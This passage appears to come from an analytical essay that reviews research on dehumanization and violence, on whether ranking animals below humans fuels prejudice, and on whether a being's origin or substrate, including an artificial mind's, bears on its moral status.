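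The psychologist Harriet Over (2019), in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, takes these quotations from a large literature and finds two claims at its core, which together make up the *dehumanization hypothesis*. The first is that people see the victims of group violence as similar to animals or things. The second is that seeing them this way weakens a natural reluctance to harm them.

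People who think dehumanization causes violence disagree about what a dehumanized person seems to lack. Smith thinks perpetrators believe that their victims have a subhuman *essence*, a hidden nature, whatever they look like. Haslam treats dehumanization as a matter of degree. People may credit others with less of what separates humans from animals, such as civility and rationality (*animalistic* dehumanization), or less of what separates humans from machines, such as warmth and emotional depth (*mechanistic* dehumanization). A manager who thinks his cleaners are a little coarse would be dehumanizing them in Haslam's sense but not in Smith's.

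Dehumanizing people also isn't quite the same as ranking them as less worthy. Most of the psychological studies measure beliefs about what other people can think and feel, so they provide only indirect evidence about perpetrators who know how much their victims suffer and don't care.

### Victims whom perpetrators blame and humiliate

The philosopher Kate Manne doubts that seeing people as human does much to protect them. As Over reports her argument, people kill rats, but they don't force rats to watch other rats die or humiliate them in public as a warning to others. Perpetrators do these things to people because they know that people can feel shame and understand a threat. The psychologist Paul Bloom has made a similar argument.

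Over adds that propagandists constantly describe their targets in terms that apply only to humans. In *The Jewish World Plague* (1939), Hermann Esser called Jews weeds, parasites and worms, but also swindlers, thieves and deceivers. Accusations like these can make a group seem threatening and guilty, which gives people a reason to attack it. White mobs in the United States, for example, often presented lynching as justice.

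People also liken themselves to animals. Propagandists in Rwanda compared Tutsis to snakes before the 1994 genocide, but American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on their own flag. People cherish many beings they consider less than human, including babies, who have little civility or refinement, and pet dogs, which even Hitler adored. Over thinks "rat" is a dangerous insult because people associate rats with disease and low status, not because rats aren't human. Calling a group of people pandas would be odd but not very offensive.

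Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021) reply in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization* that she is attacking "an unrecognizable straw man." They say that no psychologist claims dehumanization is all or nothing, that it happens to every outgroup (a group the person judging doesn't belong to), or that it always leads to harm. So someone can think immigrants are cunning and still regard them as less human than his neighbors. People's love of dogs is also irrelevant, since they can be kind to dogs and still mistreat people they think of as animals.

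This answers the simplest counterexamples but weakens the hypothesis. Vaes and colleagues even deny that most researchers claim dehumanization causes harm. In *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis*, Over (2020) responds by pointing out that Haslam and Loughnan had published an article called "How dehumanization promotes harm." She asks her critics to specify what evidence would prove them wrong, because a theory is hard to test if it allows for dehumanization with harm, dehumanization without harm and harm without dehumanization. In *Commentary on Over (2021)*, Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021) think she mostly attacks an exaggerated version of the research but raises questions the field needs.

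Smith answers Manne differently. He now holds that perpetrators see their victims as both human and subhuman, human in appearance but not in essence, and that this combination makes the victims seem uncanny and horrifying. This would explain how Esser could call the same people worms and swindlers. Over's objection is that cartoon characters are also part human and part animal, yet nobody finds them horrifying. The objection seems weak, because a cartoon mouse isn't pretending to be anything else, whereas Nazi propagandists claimed that Jews were hiding what they were.

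Her demand for a test is harder for Smith to meet. She suggests searching historical documents for both comparisons to animals and accusations that fit only humans. If animal comparisons are just one kind of slur among many, the two should appear together. But Smith's new theory also predicts this, so finding them together wouldn't settle whether she or Smith is right.

### Counting words in Nazi propaganda

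Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, tried to measure how Nazi writers described Jewish minds. They took 140 pieces of propaganda dating from November 1927 to April 1945, in English translation, and extracted the passages about Jews, about 57,000 words. A computer program then counted words for mental states and sorted them into *agency*, the ability to think and act on purpose ("plan"), and *experience*, the ability to feel ("hurt"). If denying that people have minds makes it easier to kill them, these words should have become rarer before the mass murder began, which the study dates to July 1941.

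Experience words did become rarer (p = 0.032). The drop was small, about 0.004 percentage points a month, which comes to six or seven words in every thousand over the whole period. In passages from the same documents that weren't about Jews, experience words became more common, so the decline doesn't reflect a general change in style. Words for negative emotions showed no trend, which makes it less likely that the writers were simply becoming more hostile. Agency words showed no clear trend before July 1941.

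After the killing began, agency words in the passages about Jews jumped by 0.47 percentage points. Landry and colleagues suggest that propagandists had turned to *demonization*, portraying Jews as intelligent and evil, perhaps to reassure the many executioners who felt revulsion after shooting civilians. Words such as "infernal" and "evil" also became more common. But agency words jumped by almost as much, 0.45 points, in the passages that weren't about Jews. Perhaps wartime writers talked more about plans and goals whatever their subject. Later, though, agency words grew rarer in the other passages and, if anything, more common in those about Jews (p = 0.064).

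The decline in experience words is the better evidence for the dehumanization hypothesis, though it isn't strong. Only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyze, and more than 80 percent of the months before July 1941 were missing. One person chose all the passages. The program also counts experience words but doesn't identify whom they describe. If a writer accused Jews of enjoying other people's hurt, it could count both "enjoying" and "hurt," although only "enjoying" described Jews. Landry and colleagues call their results "suggestive rather than conclusive."

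The timing is also hard to interpret. *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?* discusses the work of the sociologist Aliza Luft, who argues that dehumanizing language sometimes follows violence, because killers use it to ease their guilt. A decline that began before the Holocaust does not clearly refute her, because the Nazi regime had been persecuting Jews since 1933 and its writers already had much to justify by 1941.

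### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

Manne and Smith may each be right about different kinds of violence. In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) distinguish two motives. In *instrumental* violence, the attacker hurts the victim to get something else, as a mugger does to get money. In *moral* violence, the attacker wants the victim to suffer because he thinks the victim deserves it. They predicted that denying that a victim has a mind would make only instrumental violence easier, because there is little satisfaction in punishing someone who can't feel the punishment or understand what it is for.

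In the first of five experiments on Americans recruited online, 187 people rated how far certain groups could make plans, feel pain, love and hate. The less of a mind people saw in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals, the more they approved of sweatshops and animal experiments (r = −0.39, which accounts for about 15 percent of the variation in approval). For murderers and enemy soldiers, approval of executing or killing them was unrelated to how much of a mind people saw in them (r = −0.01).

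In the second experiment, 101 people answered questions about drone strikes. When the question mentioned the deaths of Iraqi civilians, people who saw less of a mind in those civilians approved more of the strikes (r = −0.34). When it mentioned the deaths of ISIS terrorists, the correlation was weak and could easily have been due to chance (r = 0.11).

In the third experiment, designed to test cause and effect, 363 people imagined breaking a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some read only that the stranger was a man, while others read that he was John, aged 29, ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure. When the motive was money, people were more willing to break the unnamed man's thumb than John's (4.64 against 3.90 on a seven-point scale), a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. When the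 motive was punishment, the description made almost no difference (4.04 against 4.13).

This is weaker support than it looks. The hypothesis requires the description to affect people's willingness to harm someone for money more than their willingness to harm him as punishment, and the direct test of that difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086). Also, calling someone "a man" doesn't deny that he has a mind, and people may be reluctant to hurt John simply because they know something about him.

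The last two experiments reversed the order. In each, about 350 people rated a stranger's mind on a five-point scale, and half of them first imagined pricking his finger with a pin, for $10 or to punish him for being evil. In the fifth experiment, the stranger was asleep.

| Stranger | Reason for harm | Rating without imagined harm | Rating after imagined harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | Money | 4.46 | 3.91 |
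| Awake | Punishment | 3.78 | 3.98 |
| Asleep | Money | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Asleep | Punishment | 2.98 | 3.60 |

People who imagined hurting an ordinary stranger for money saw less of a mind in him, which fits Luft's idea that dehumanization can follow harm as well as precede it. People who imagined punishing a sleeping villain saw more of a mind in him. A pinprick would presumably wake a sleeper whether it was done as punishment or for money, so waking can't explain the result. In 2024, Holzmeister and colleagues reported that they had successfully replicated Rai and colleagues' work.

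Rai and colleagues infer that Nazi comparisons of Jews to rats may have mainly reduced the German public's sympathy rather than increased Nazi officials' hatred. Their distinction also fits the regime's different reasons for killing disabled people, whom it considered a burden, and Jews, whom it presented as conspirators who deserved punishment.

Punishment can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Nazis also murdered Jewish babies, who had conspired against nobody. To think a baby deserves death, someone has to believe that guilt passes from parent to child. That belief is close to Smith's idea of an evil essence, and it clearly ranks people by origin. So even violence that its perpetrators see as just may depend on treating a whole line of descent as less worthy. By contrast, someone who supports executing a convicted murderer needn't rank him below anyone.

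The two kinds of violence may also be harder to separate than these experiments suggest. Bastian, Denson and Haslam (2013), in *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, found that people who felt more anger, disgust or contempt toward criminals also dehumanized them more (correlations of about 0.2 to 0.4). Bastian's team measured dehumanization by asking about human character traits, whereas Rai and colleagues asked only about a victim's thoughts and feelings. When Fincher and colleagues objected that this second measure was too narrow, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018), in *Reply to Fincher et al*, called its narrowness "a feature of our research, not a bug." Their reply is reasonable, because a broad measure can pick up ordinary condemnation along with dehumanization.

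Later work suggests that this does happen. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* reports six studies with analyses planned in advance. As Bastian's team had found, people who credited criminals with fewer human traits favored harsher punishments, but the undesirability of the traits, rather than their humanness, predicted the punishments.

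### Dehumanization or dislike?

A popular measure called the Ascent of Man has a similar problem. People see a picture of an ape becoming an upright human and place a group somewhere along it. *Why we dehumanize illegal immigrants* examined the reasons Americans gave for placing illegal immigrants low on the scale. They mostly mentioned lawbreaking, and some had misunderstood the scale or took their rating back. *‘It’s not just immoral!’* found that people rated wrongdoers as less evolved the more harmful their acts were (r = −0.53). Some of these people may have used the picture to express disapproval, without believing anything about anyone's mind.

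The largest dispute concerns *infrahumanization*, a subtle form of dehumanization in which people credit outgroups with fewer uniquely human emotions. Researchers give participants a list that mixes such emotions, like remorse and nostalgia, with emotions people think animals share, like fear and surprise. Participants then say which ones are typical of their own group and which are typical of another. They tend to reserve the uniquely human emotions for their own group, even unpleasant ones such as guilt. Researchers took this as proof that they weren't measuring mere dislike, since someone who simply disliked a group would readily attribute unpleasant emotions to it.

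Florence Enock and her colleagues, including Over, noticed that people think well of someone who feels guilty after doing wrong, even though guilt is unpleasant to feel. Denying that foreigners feel guilt may therefore be just another way of calling them unkind, rather than less human. Enock's team ran new studies that included nasty emotions that are uniquely human, such as contempt and arrogance. Participants credited outgroups with fewer kind emotions and more unkind ones, whether or not the emotions were uniquely human. In a further study, denying people uniquely human emotions no longer predicted being less helpful to them once the researchers controlled for kindness.

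In *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?*, Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues (2025) checked how widespread the flaw is. They asked 600 people to rate 250 emotion words, with separate groups judging how uniquely human each emotion was, how pleasant it was and how kind someone who often felt it would be. They then looked up the ratings for the words used in 152 earlier studies. In 121 of those studies, or about 80 percent, the uniquely human emotions were also rated as kinder than the other emotions. In 25 they were rated as less kind, and only six studies had matched the two sets of emotions for kindness. Among the 22 studies reported in the ten most cited papers, 21 used uniquely human emotions that were rated as kinder.

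Across all 250 words, the emotions people considered more human were slightly less kind (r = −0.13), so the problem came from the words researchers happened to choose. Infrahumanization may still be real, but in most of these studies nobody can tell whether participants saw an outgroup as less human or just less nice.

Vaes thinks Enock and her colleagues underestimate the evidence against their view. He repeated some of their studies but had participants rate how typical each trait was of a group and how human it was. He then checked whether the traits each participant considered most human were also the ones they considered most typical of the group. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (Vaes, Dapor and colleagues, 2026) reports that this link was weaker for outgroups, beyond what prejudice against them explained.

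This lets participants decide what counts as human, so the researchers' choice of traits matters less. But calling someone "human" can also be a compliment. Vaes and colleagues had earlier cited evidence that people judge the same trait, even irrationality, to be more human when they are told it is typical of their own group. Someone who calls his own group's faults "only human" may therefore be excusing them without denying that outsiders have minds.

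In the Trento group's more recent experiments, which use no words, participants watch a series of human faces while electrodes record their brain activity. Every so often, a face appears that is 70 percent doll. An unexpected image normally produces a burst of brain activity called the P300 a quarter to half a second later, and the burst is larger the more the image stands out. In almost all of the four studies, a doll-like face stood out less when the faces belonged to an outgroup. Vaes and colleagues conclude that the brain separates people from objects less sharply when the people are outsiders. An earlier signal, at about 170 milliseconds, distinguished humans from dolls equally well for both groups. Vaes and colleagues think the brain first detects a mind and then attributes more or less of one, which would explain how people can dehumanize someone they recognize as human.

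The choice of adjectives can't easily explain these results, but they may have a more ordinary explanation. People are generally worse at telling apart faces from other ethnic groups, so a doll might stand out less among faces that already look alike to them. However, the smaller response was associated with a separate, indirect measure of how much mind people attributed to others, which makes the Trento interpretation more plausible.

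Research on children also suggests that dehumanization differs from dislike. Vaes and colleagues describe studies in which children between three and six joined groups invented for the experiment. The children preferred their own group whether or not they understood that other people can hold false beliefs, but only those who understood this rated the other group as less human. Other findings are mixed. *Experimental Evidence of Peer Gender Nonconformity Triggering Dehumanization in Children* reports that children dehumanize classmates who don't behave as boys or girls are supposed to. *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization in Children’s Evaluation* found no such effect using lists of emotions and traits.

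### From the laboratory to the killers

Researchers can't ethically test whether dehumanization makes people kill, so they measure willingness to prick a finger or approve of a drone strike. These judgments matter in their own right because far more people tolerate an atrocity than commit one, and a voter who approves of a bombing is doing much the same thing as a participant who fills in a questionnaire. We learn less from these experiments about a man who shoots people at close range, day after day, among comrades doing the same. He can see his victims' faces, is under orders, and may be drunk or afraid.

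Propaganda doesn't show what killers thought. Propagandists wrote what they wanted readers to believe, and many readers may not have believed it. The revulsion that Landry and colleagues mention among the executioners suggests that years of propaganda had not taught them to think of shooting Jews as pest control. Killers' own accounts are closer to the event, and some killers have said in interviews that they didn't see their victims as human. But they said this afterward, when it made them look less guilty than admitting that they knew they were killing people.

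The historian Walter Johnson's point about slaveholders, who relied on the human abilities of the people they enslaved, applies to many of these cases. Perpetrators can know what their victims feel and not care, or want them to feel it. For this reason, Over warns that campaigns to "humanize" a hated group could backfire if they lead people to dwell on the group's supposed malice. Rai and colleagues still think such campaigns can reduce violence that depends on indifference. Telling a comfortable public how much refugees miss their children might well win the refugees some help. It would do little to stop a mob that believes the refugees are murderers and wants them to suffer. Showing the mob that the accusation is false would probably be more useful.

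## Does ranking animals below humans increase prejudice against people?

Kymlicka expects people who think better of animals to find it harder to degrade each other, while those who defend a moral line between humans and animals fear that blurring it will make people treat some humans worse. Psychologists can test these predictions by changing how people see animals and then asking what they think of immigrants or ethnic minorities.

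### The interspecies model of prejudice

The best-known theory in this area comes from the Canadian psychologists Kimberly Costello and Gordon Hodson. Costello (2012), in *Determinants and Consequences of Dehumanization*, sets it out as a chain:

1. Someone believes that a wide gap separates humans from animals, with humans on top.
2. This belief makes the person more likely to see an outgroup as animal-like, and makes that view more degrading.
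3. Seeing the group this way leads to prejudice against it.

Step 2 contains two claims. Seeing a wide gap between humans and animals might make people dehumanize others more often, or it might make each comparison of a person to an animal more harmful. The second claim is closer to Kymlicka's hope, since he wants the word "animal" to lose its force as an insult. But the studies mostly test the first, by checking whether people who see a wider gap also attribute fewer "uniquely human" qualities to outgroups.

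In *Exploring the roots of dehumanization*, Costello and Hodson (2010) first surveyed university students. Those who saw animals and humans as fairly similar attributed more human qualities to immigrants, and students who did so had more favorable attitudes toward immigrants.

In a follow-up experiment, students read one of four editorials arguing that animals are similar to humans, that humans are similar to animals, that animals are inferior to humans, or that humans are superior to animals. They then rated the extent to which immigrants had uniquely human traits and emotions. Students who read that animals are similar to humans dehumanized immigrants less than the other three groups did. They were also more inclined to think of immigrants and Canadians as "we" and felt more empathy for immigrants, and both predicted more favorable attitudes.

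An earlier thesis by Costello, *Re-huminization*, appears to describe the same experiment, with a fifth group that read a neutral text. Its summary reports less prejudice after the editorial on animals' similarity to humans, but doesn't claim that the editorials on human superiority increased prejudice. Perhaps students learned nothing new from those editorials, since most people already think humans are superior. If so, the experiment would show that describing animals favorably can reduce prejudice, which isn't quite the same as showing that ranking them lower increases it.

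The editorials differed in content as well as in the direction of the comparison. The first said that animals, like humans, can make choices and understand cause and effect, while the second said that humans, like animals, often act on instincts such as hunger and lust. A student might feel warmer toward everybody after reading about animals' abilities than after reading about human instincts, regardless of how wide she thought the gap between humans and animals was.

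Costello and Hodson's measure of dehumanization may also reflect dislike, a flaw that Bunce and colleagues found in most studies of uniquely human emotions. The measure treats openness and conscientiousness as uniquely human, but these traits are also flattering, so a student who denied them to immigrants may simply have disliked immigrants. If so, attitudes may still have improved, but it is less clear that seeing immigrants as more human caused the improvement.

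### Raising animals or lowering people

People can stress their likeness to animals without becoming any kinder to them. Bastian, Costello and colleagues (2012), in *When Closing the Human–Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern*, show this with an advertising campaign for Australian meat producers in which the actor Sam Neill danced with an orangutan and presented eating red meat as an instinct. They suspected that the direction of the comparison matters, because saying that a cow is like a person draws attention to what the cow can feel, while saying that a person is like a cow may only excuse the person's appetites.

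In their first study, 36 Australian students spent ten minutes writing about how humans and animals are alike. About half mainly described animals as human-like, and the others described humans as animal-like. Students in the first group later marked an average of 20.4 out of 26 animals as deserving their moral concern, compared with 14.1 in the second group. They also thought a cow could feel more than the second group did. But the students chose how to make the comparison, so those who already cared about animals may have been more likely to describe them as human-like.

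The second study corrected this by assigning 52 other students to read one of the two similarity editorials from 2010. Those who read that animals are like humans marked 15.0 animals on average, against 10.1 for the others. The researchers had dropped two students from the lower-scoring group because they marked more than 23 animals each. Including them would have raised that group's average to at least 11.2, and the difference would no longer have been statistically significant by the usual standard.

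The third study is the most relevant because it also asked about people. In it, 109 Canadian psychology students, none of them vegetarian, each wrote about what makes animals similar to humans, what makes humans similar to animals, or what makes telephones similar to computers. They then marked which animals deserved concern and answered questions about speciesism, such as whether raising cattle for food is acceptable. They also rated, from 0 to 100, how much they would feel like intervening if someone treated members of five groups unfairly: Black people, Asians, Muslims, Aboriginal people and immigrants. For this question, the researchers excluded students who belonged to any of the groups, leaving 90.

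| Essay topic | Animals marked | Speciesism (1 to 5) | Concern for the five groups (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals are like humans | 14.6 | 2.15 | 82.8 |
| Humans are like animals | 10.7 | 2.61 | 71.4 |
| Telephones are like computers | 10.9 | 2.54 | 77.0 |

Students who compared animals to humans marked more animals and were less speciesist than students in the other two groups, who hardly differed from each other.

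The result for people is less clear. Students who wrote that animals are like humans showed more concern for the five groups than those who wrote that humans are like animals (p = 0.011), a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. But they scored only 5.8 points higher than students who wrote about telephones (p = 0.19), and the students who wrote that humans are like animals scored 5.6 points lower than the telephone group (p = 0.22). Both of these differences could easily be chance.

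So either essay, or both, could have produced the difference. If writing about human-like animals made students kinder to people, that favors raising the status of animals. But writing about animal-like humans may have made students less kind, which is roughly what defenders of the species line fear. Bastian and colleagues conclude that the first essay increased concern for people, because students who wrote it showed more concern than the other two groups combined (p = 0.026). That comparison doesn't show which essay had the effect, since one of the two combined groups wrote the second essay and may have become less concerned as a result.

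These experiments provide no evidence that people who think better of animals treat immigrants worse. They do give those who defend a moral line between humans and other species some reason to object to campaigns that tell people they are only animals. An advocate who wants to help both hens and refugees would be wiser to describe what a hen can feel instead.

### The study of children

Costello also studied White children between six and ten, along with some of their parents. The children attributed fewer uniquely human characteristics to a Black child than to a White child. Those who saw a wider gap between humans and animals were more prejudiced, and their tendency to dehumanize the Black child statistically explained the link. This held after Costello controlled for the children's age, sex and social-cognitive skills, and for their parents' prejudice and style of discipline. The children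 therefore weren't simply repeating their parents' prejudices, but a survey taken at one time can't show which of their own beliefs came first.

Some children then watched a video about the similarities between humans and animals, and afterward saw a smaller gap between the two. Faunalytics' *Explaining Dehumanization Among Children*, a summary for animal advocates, says that the video "moderated children's attitudes towards humans and animals". Costello's own summary says only that it narrowed the perceived gap. If the interspecies model is right, a narrower gap should reduce prejudice, but testing that would require measuring prejudice separately.

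Most people don't find the model plausible. When Costello asked adults without training in the subject what causes dehumanization, they strongly rejected the idea that the gap between humans and animals causes it, or that narrowing the gap would help solve it. Yet those who saw a wider gap dehumanized others more. They could be wrong about the cause, since people often misjudge the sources of their own attitudes, but the correlation doesn't prove it, because something else might produce both the perceived gap and the dehumanization.

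### A common root

One possible link between bias against animals and prejudice against people is *social dominance orientation*, a preference for hierarchy and inequality between groups. Someone high in this preference might agree that some groups of people belong at the top and others at the bottom. *Social Dominance Orientation Connects Prejudicial Human-Human and Human-Animal Relations* (Dhont, Hodson and colleagues, 2014) proposed that it underlies bias against both animals and human outgroups. *Common Ideological Roots of Speciesism and Generalized Ethnic Prejudice* (Dhont, Hodson and Leite, 2016) tested the idea in Belgium, Britain and the United States. All three studies found that social dominance orientation was a key factor connecting speciesism with ethnic prejudice, according to *The Elephant in the Room* (Choubak and Safdar, 2020), a review of this research.

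Two attitudes can be correlated because they share a cause, even if neither affects the other. In a hypothetical town of 200 adults, 100 like hierarchy and 100 don't. Among those who like it, 80 percent look down on pigs and 80 percent look down on immigrants. Among the others, 20 percent look down on pigs and 20 percent look down on immigrants. Within each group, people who look down on pigs are no more likely than the rest to look down on immigrants. Across the whole town, however, 68 of the 100 people who look down on pigs also look down on immigrants, compared with 32 of the 100 who don't look down on pigs.

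In the town, a liking for hierarchy leads people to look down on both pigs and immigrants, though a psychologist who surveyed them might conclude that contempt for pigs causes contempt for immigrants. Suppose a documentary persuades everyone in town that pigs are clever and deserve respect. The 100 people who looked down on immigrants still do, because the film didn't change their liking for hierarchy. A film that weakened this liking might have improved both attitudes.

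The interspecies model and the common root can both be right. Costello and Hodson found that students who preferred hierarchy also saw a wider gap between humans and animals, so this preference could lead to prejudice partly by widening that gap. If so, narrowing the gap would reduce prejudice somewhat even if people still preferred hierarchy. Costello's thesis offers a little support for this, since the editorial on animals' similarity to humans worked "to some extent" on people high in social dominance orientation.

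In another study, however, Costello and Hodson changed how people saw immigrants without mentioning animals. Canadians who preferred hierarchy were more likely to deny immigrants uniquely human emotions after reading that immigrants threatened Canadian values and traditions. A politician could presumably do the same without changing anyone's opinion of animals. Hodson and Dhont (2023), in *An integrated psychology of (animalistic) dehumanization requires a focus on human-animal relations*, still think psychologists need to study how people relate to animals to understand this kind of dehumanization. They may well be right, but changing those relations isn't necessarily the best way to reduce it.

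### What surveys can show

Large surveys generally find that people who care less about animals also care less about some groups of people. *Prejudice Across Species Lines* surveyed 1,566 Dutch participants and found that prejudice against people was correlated with a range of attitudes, feelings and habits connected with eating meat. Most of the correlations remained after adjusting for factors such as gender, education, religion and political orientation. The political scientists Yon Soo Park and Benjamin Valentino found a similar pattern in the United States, where supporters of animal rights were more likely to support the rights of disadvantaged people, including racial minorities and undocumented immigrants.

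These results are evidence against the suspicion that people who care about animals must have less concern for humans. Choubak and Safdar cite similar evidence that people in animal protection groups tend to feel more empathy for other humans than the general public does. But researchers can't use a survey to distinguish the interspecies model from the common-root explanation, because both predict that the attitudes will be correlated.

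Evidence about violence has the same limitation. People who abuse animals often abuse children or partners too, and adolescents who see animal abuse at home are more likely to bully, much as Kant would have expected. But a man who hits his dog and his wife may do both because he is violent, in which case stopping him from hitting the dog wouldn't protect her. A social worker should still treat an injured dog as a warning that people in the household may be at risk.

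### Tests by other researchers

Much of the evidence for the interspecies model comes from Costello, Hodson and their collaborators. Choubak and Safdar wrote in 2020 that psychologists had done relatively little research on how speciesism relates to bias against people. There are still few independent tests, and their results don't agree well.

One of the more informative studies is *Uticaj opažene sličnosti ljudi i životinja na međugrupne odnose* (Budžak, 2025), a University of Belgrade dissertation that reports a survey of 255 people and two experiments with 214 and 265 participants. In the survey, people who saw more similarity between humans and animals were less speciesist and had more empathy for both. But they didn't dehumanize ethnic minorities less, and they weren't more willing to accept them in close relationships (psychologists call such willingness lower *social distance*). This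 is a problem for the model, which predicts less dehumanization and more acceptance.

The two experiments compared people who read about the similarity of humans and animals with people who read a neutral text. In both, reading about similarity reduced speciesism. In the second, it also reduced dehumanization of ethnic minorities, increased empathy for them and made people more inclined to include them in a common identity. These results give some support to Budžak's recommendation to stress that animals are sentient and resemble humans in many ways. But social distance didn't change. A Serbian reader might feel more empathy for Roma without being more willing to have them as neighbors, which is less change than the model's supporters would hope for.

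Nearly everyone in these studies lives in Europe, North America or Australia. The gap between humans and animals may mean something quite different in places where many people avoid meat for religious reasons or herd animals for a living. Researchers would need to test the model there before concluding that it holds for people in general.

### From an essay to a society

The participants in the third study by Bastian and colleagues were psychology students with an average age of 19, and about four in five were women. They answered the questions soon after writing their essays, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Saying that one would feel like standing up for immigrants also requires no sacrifice. There is good reason to doubt that such results reveal much about farms, courts or governments.

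A defender of the model could answer that a short essay is a weak intervention. If ten minutes of thinking about animals' similarity to humans can change what students say about immigrants, a childhood among people who respect animals might change much more. That is possible, but longer exposure doesn't always have a larger effect. People who hear the same message for years may stop noticing it, or may learn to respect animals without applying the lesson to anyone else.

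Nazi Germany protected animals by law while it persecuted people. In India, vegetarianism and reverence for cows have coexisted with caste for many centuries. Neither society treated all animals as equal to humans, so these cases don't refute the interspecies model. But they show that a lasting institution can raise the standing of some animals and leave a hierarchy among people intact.

There is also some evidence from death penalty cases, not just questionnaires, that comparisons with animals matter. Costello describes research by Phillip Atiba Goff and colleagues, which found that Black defendants were more likely to be sentenced to death when American news reports portrayed them in more ape-like terms. But reporters may have used harsher language about defendants whose crimes were worse, and the finding doesn't show that jurors with a higher opinion of apes would have been more lenient.

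A better test would follow people in several countries for years, including some who had come to think much better of animals, and record how they voted, hired and chose their neighbors. It would also have to measure whether they had come to dislike hierarchy in general. Without such evidence, a government that wants to reduce prejudice against immigrants has little reason to start by changing how its citizens view animals.

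## Can a being's origin or function justify treating it as less worthy?

Even if looking down on pigs never made anyone look down on immigrants, it could still be unfair to pigs. When people give a being's interests less weight, they often appeal to its origin or purpose, saying that it's only a pig, or that farmers bred it for bacon. Both appeals are easy to confuse with better ones, since a being's origin can be evidence of what it can feel, and its job can affect what others may ask of it.

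### Origin as a reason and origin as evidence

When five children in Louisiana sued over the death of their mother, Louise Levy, the state courts dismissed the suit because the children were born outside marriage. In *Levy v. Louisiana* (1968), the US Supreme Court ruled for the children, partly because the circumstances of their birth had nothing to do with the wrong done to their mother.

The Louisiana courts had treated origin as a reason in itself. They counted birth outside marriage against the children regardless of what the children were like or how much they had lost. Caste works the same way. Villagers who keep a woman from the well because of her parents' caste don't need an opinion about her abilities, and learning more about her wouldn't change their minds.

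Origin can also be evidence. If a man's mother had Huntington's disease, his doctor has good grounds for offering him a test. But once the test comes back negative, the doctor can learn nothing more from the mother's illness about whether he will get it. We can test people who claim to use ancestry only as evidence by checking whether they set it aside once they have direct evidence. An employer may say that he turns away low-caste applicants because most of them had poor schooling. If he also turns away the one with an excellent degree, he is using caste itself as a reason.

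Sentience is harder to check than schooling, so a being's biological makeup may remain useful as evidence for much longer. Philosophers disagree about how useful it is. "Biologicists" think consciousness depends on the details of living tissue, while "functionalists" think any material will do if it is organized in the right way. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) presents an argument he developed with Jeremy Pober. Many complex species have presumably evolved elsewhere in the universe, some from materials unlike ours, and it would be strange if only beings made like us were conscious. This is a good reason to expect consciousness in some unfamiliar kinds of body, but it is weaker evidence about computer chips, on which Schwitzgebel and Pober disagree.

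A person can reasonably doubt that a computer feels anything, given what it is made of. It would be quite different to accept that the computer suffers and then give its suffering less weight because it happens in silicon.

### Bostrom and Yudkowsky's two principles

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, state two principles against using origin or material as a reason:

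- **Substrate non-discrimination:** two beings that differ only in "the substrate of their implementation", meaning what they are made of, have the same moral status, provided that they have the same functionality and the same conscious experience.
- **Ontogeny non-discrimination:** under the same condition, two beings have the same moral status if they differ only in "how they came into existence".

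"Functionality" here means what a being's mind can do, such as learn, reason and respond to its surroundings, rather than the use others make of the being. A hen on an egg farm and her sister in a family's garden have the same functionality but different functions, because one supplies eggs and the other is a pet.

A human clone is a good test of the ontogeny principle. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that even people who oppose reproductive cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same moral status as any other baby. They can think scientists were wrong to make her without thinking she matters less. The principle applies the same view to minds that engineers design from scratch.

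Origin can still affect status by affecting the mind. Suppose a procedure during pregnancy causes a fetus to develop without a brain. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think the resulting child has a different status from other children, but only because it has no mind. A child who naturally developed without a brain would have the same status as this one. In *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001), Bostrom had written, without any condition, that a being's status "is not affected by how it came into existence." The later version is better because the procedure did affect this child's status.

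But because the principles apply only to beings with the same functionality and experience, they cover very few actual cases. A pig and a person differ in both, so Kagan can rank the person higher without violating either principle. The principles do conflict with ranking beings by species. If an animal and a profoundly disabled woman had the same abilities and experiences, they would differ only in descent and bodily material, and under the two principles together they would have the same status.

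Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest that denying the substrate principle would resemble racism, because what a being is made of, like skin color, lacks moral significance. This comparison is persuasive against someone who admits that two minds are alike but still prefers the carbon-based one. Bernard Williams, who thought that being human could matter in itself, would say that the comparison assumes what it needs to prove.

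Equal status wouldn't always lead to equal treatment, because artificial minds could have unusual interests. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a digital mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human brain. If it and a woman were in equally intense pain for one minute of clock time, the digital mind would experience nearly 17 hours of pain. They propose, without arguing for it, that experienced duration is what counts. A doctor who accepted this could treat the digital mind first without ranking the woman lower.

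### The no-relevant-difference argument

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, start from a weaker assumption about what matters. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If one being deserves less moral consideration than another, there must be a relevant difference between them that explains this.
2. Some possible artificial beings don't differ from humans in any relevant respect.
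3. So some possible artificial beings deserve a similar degree of moral consideration to humans.

Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument leaves open which differences are relevant. A follower of Kant can choose differences in rationality, and a utilitarian can choose differences in the capacity for pleasure and pain. Schwitzgebel and Garza themselves think that only psychological and social properties matter directly, and that a body or a brain matters only through its effects on those properties.

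Most objections concern the claim that such beings are possible. One is that perhaps nothing artificial could be conscious. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that even John Searle, the best-known critic of the idea that running a program is enough for understanding, objected only to a particular way of building artificial minds. Their conclusion is also modest, since they don't predict that anyone will ever build a being that deserves such consideration.

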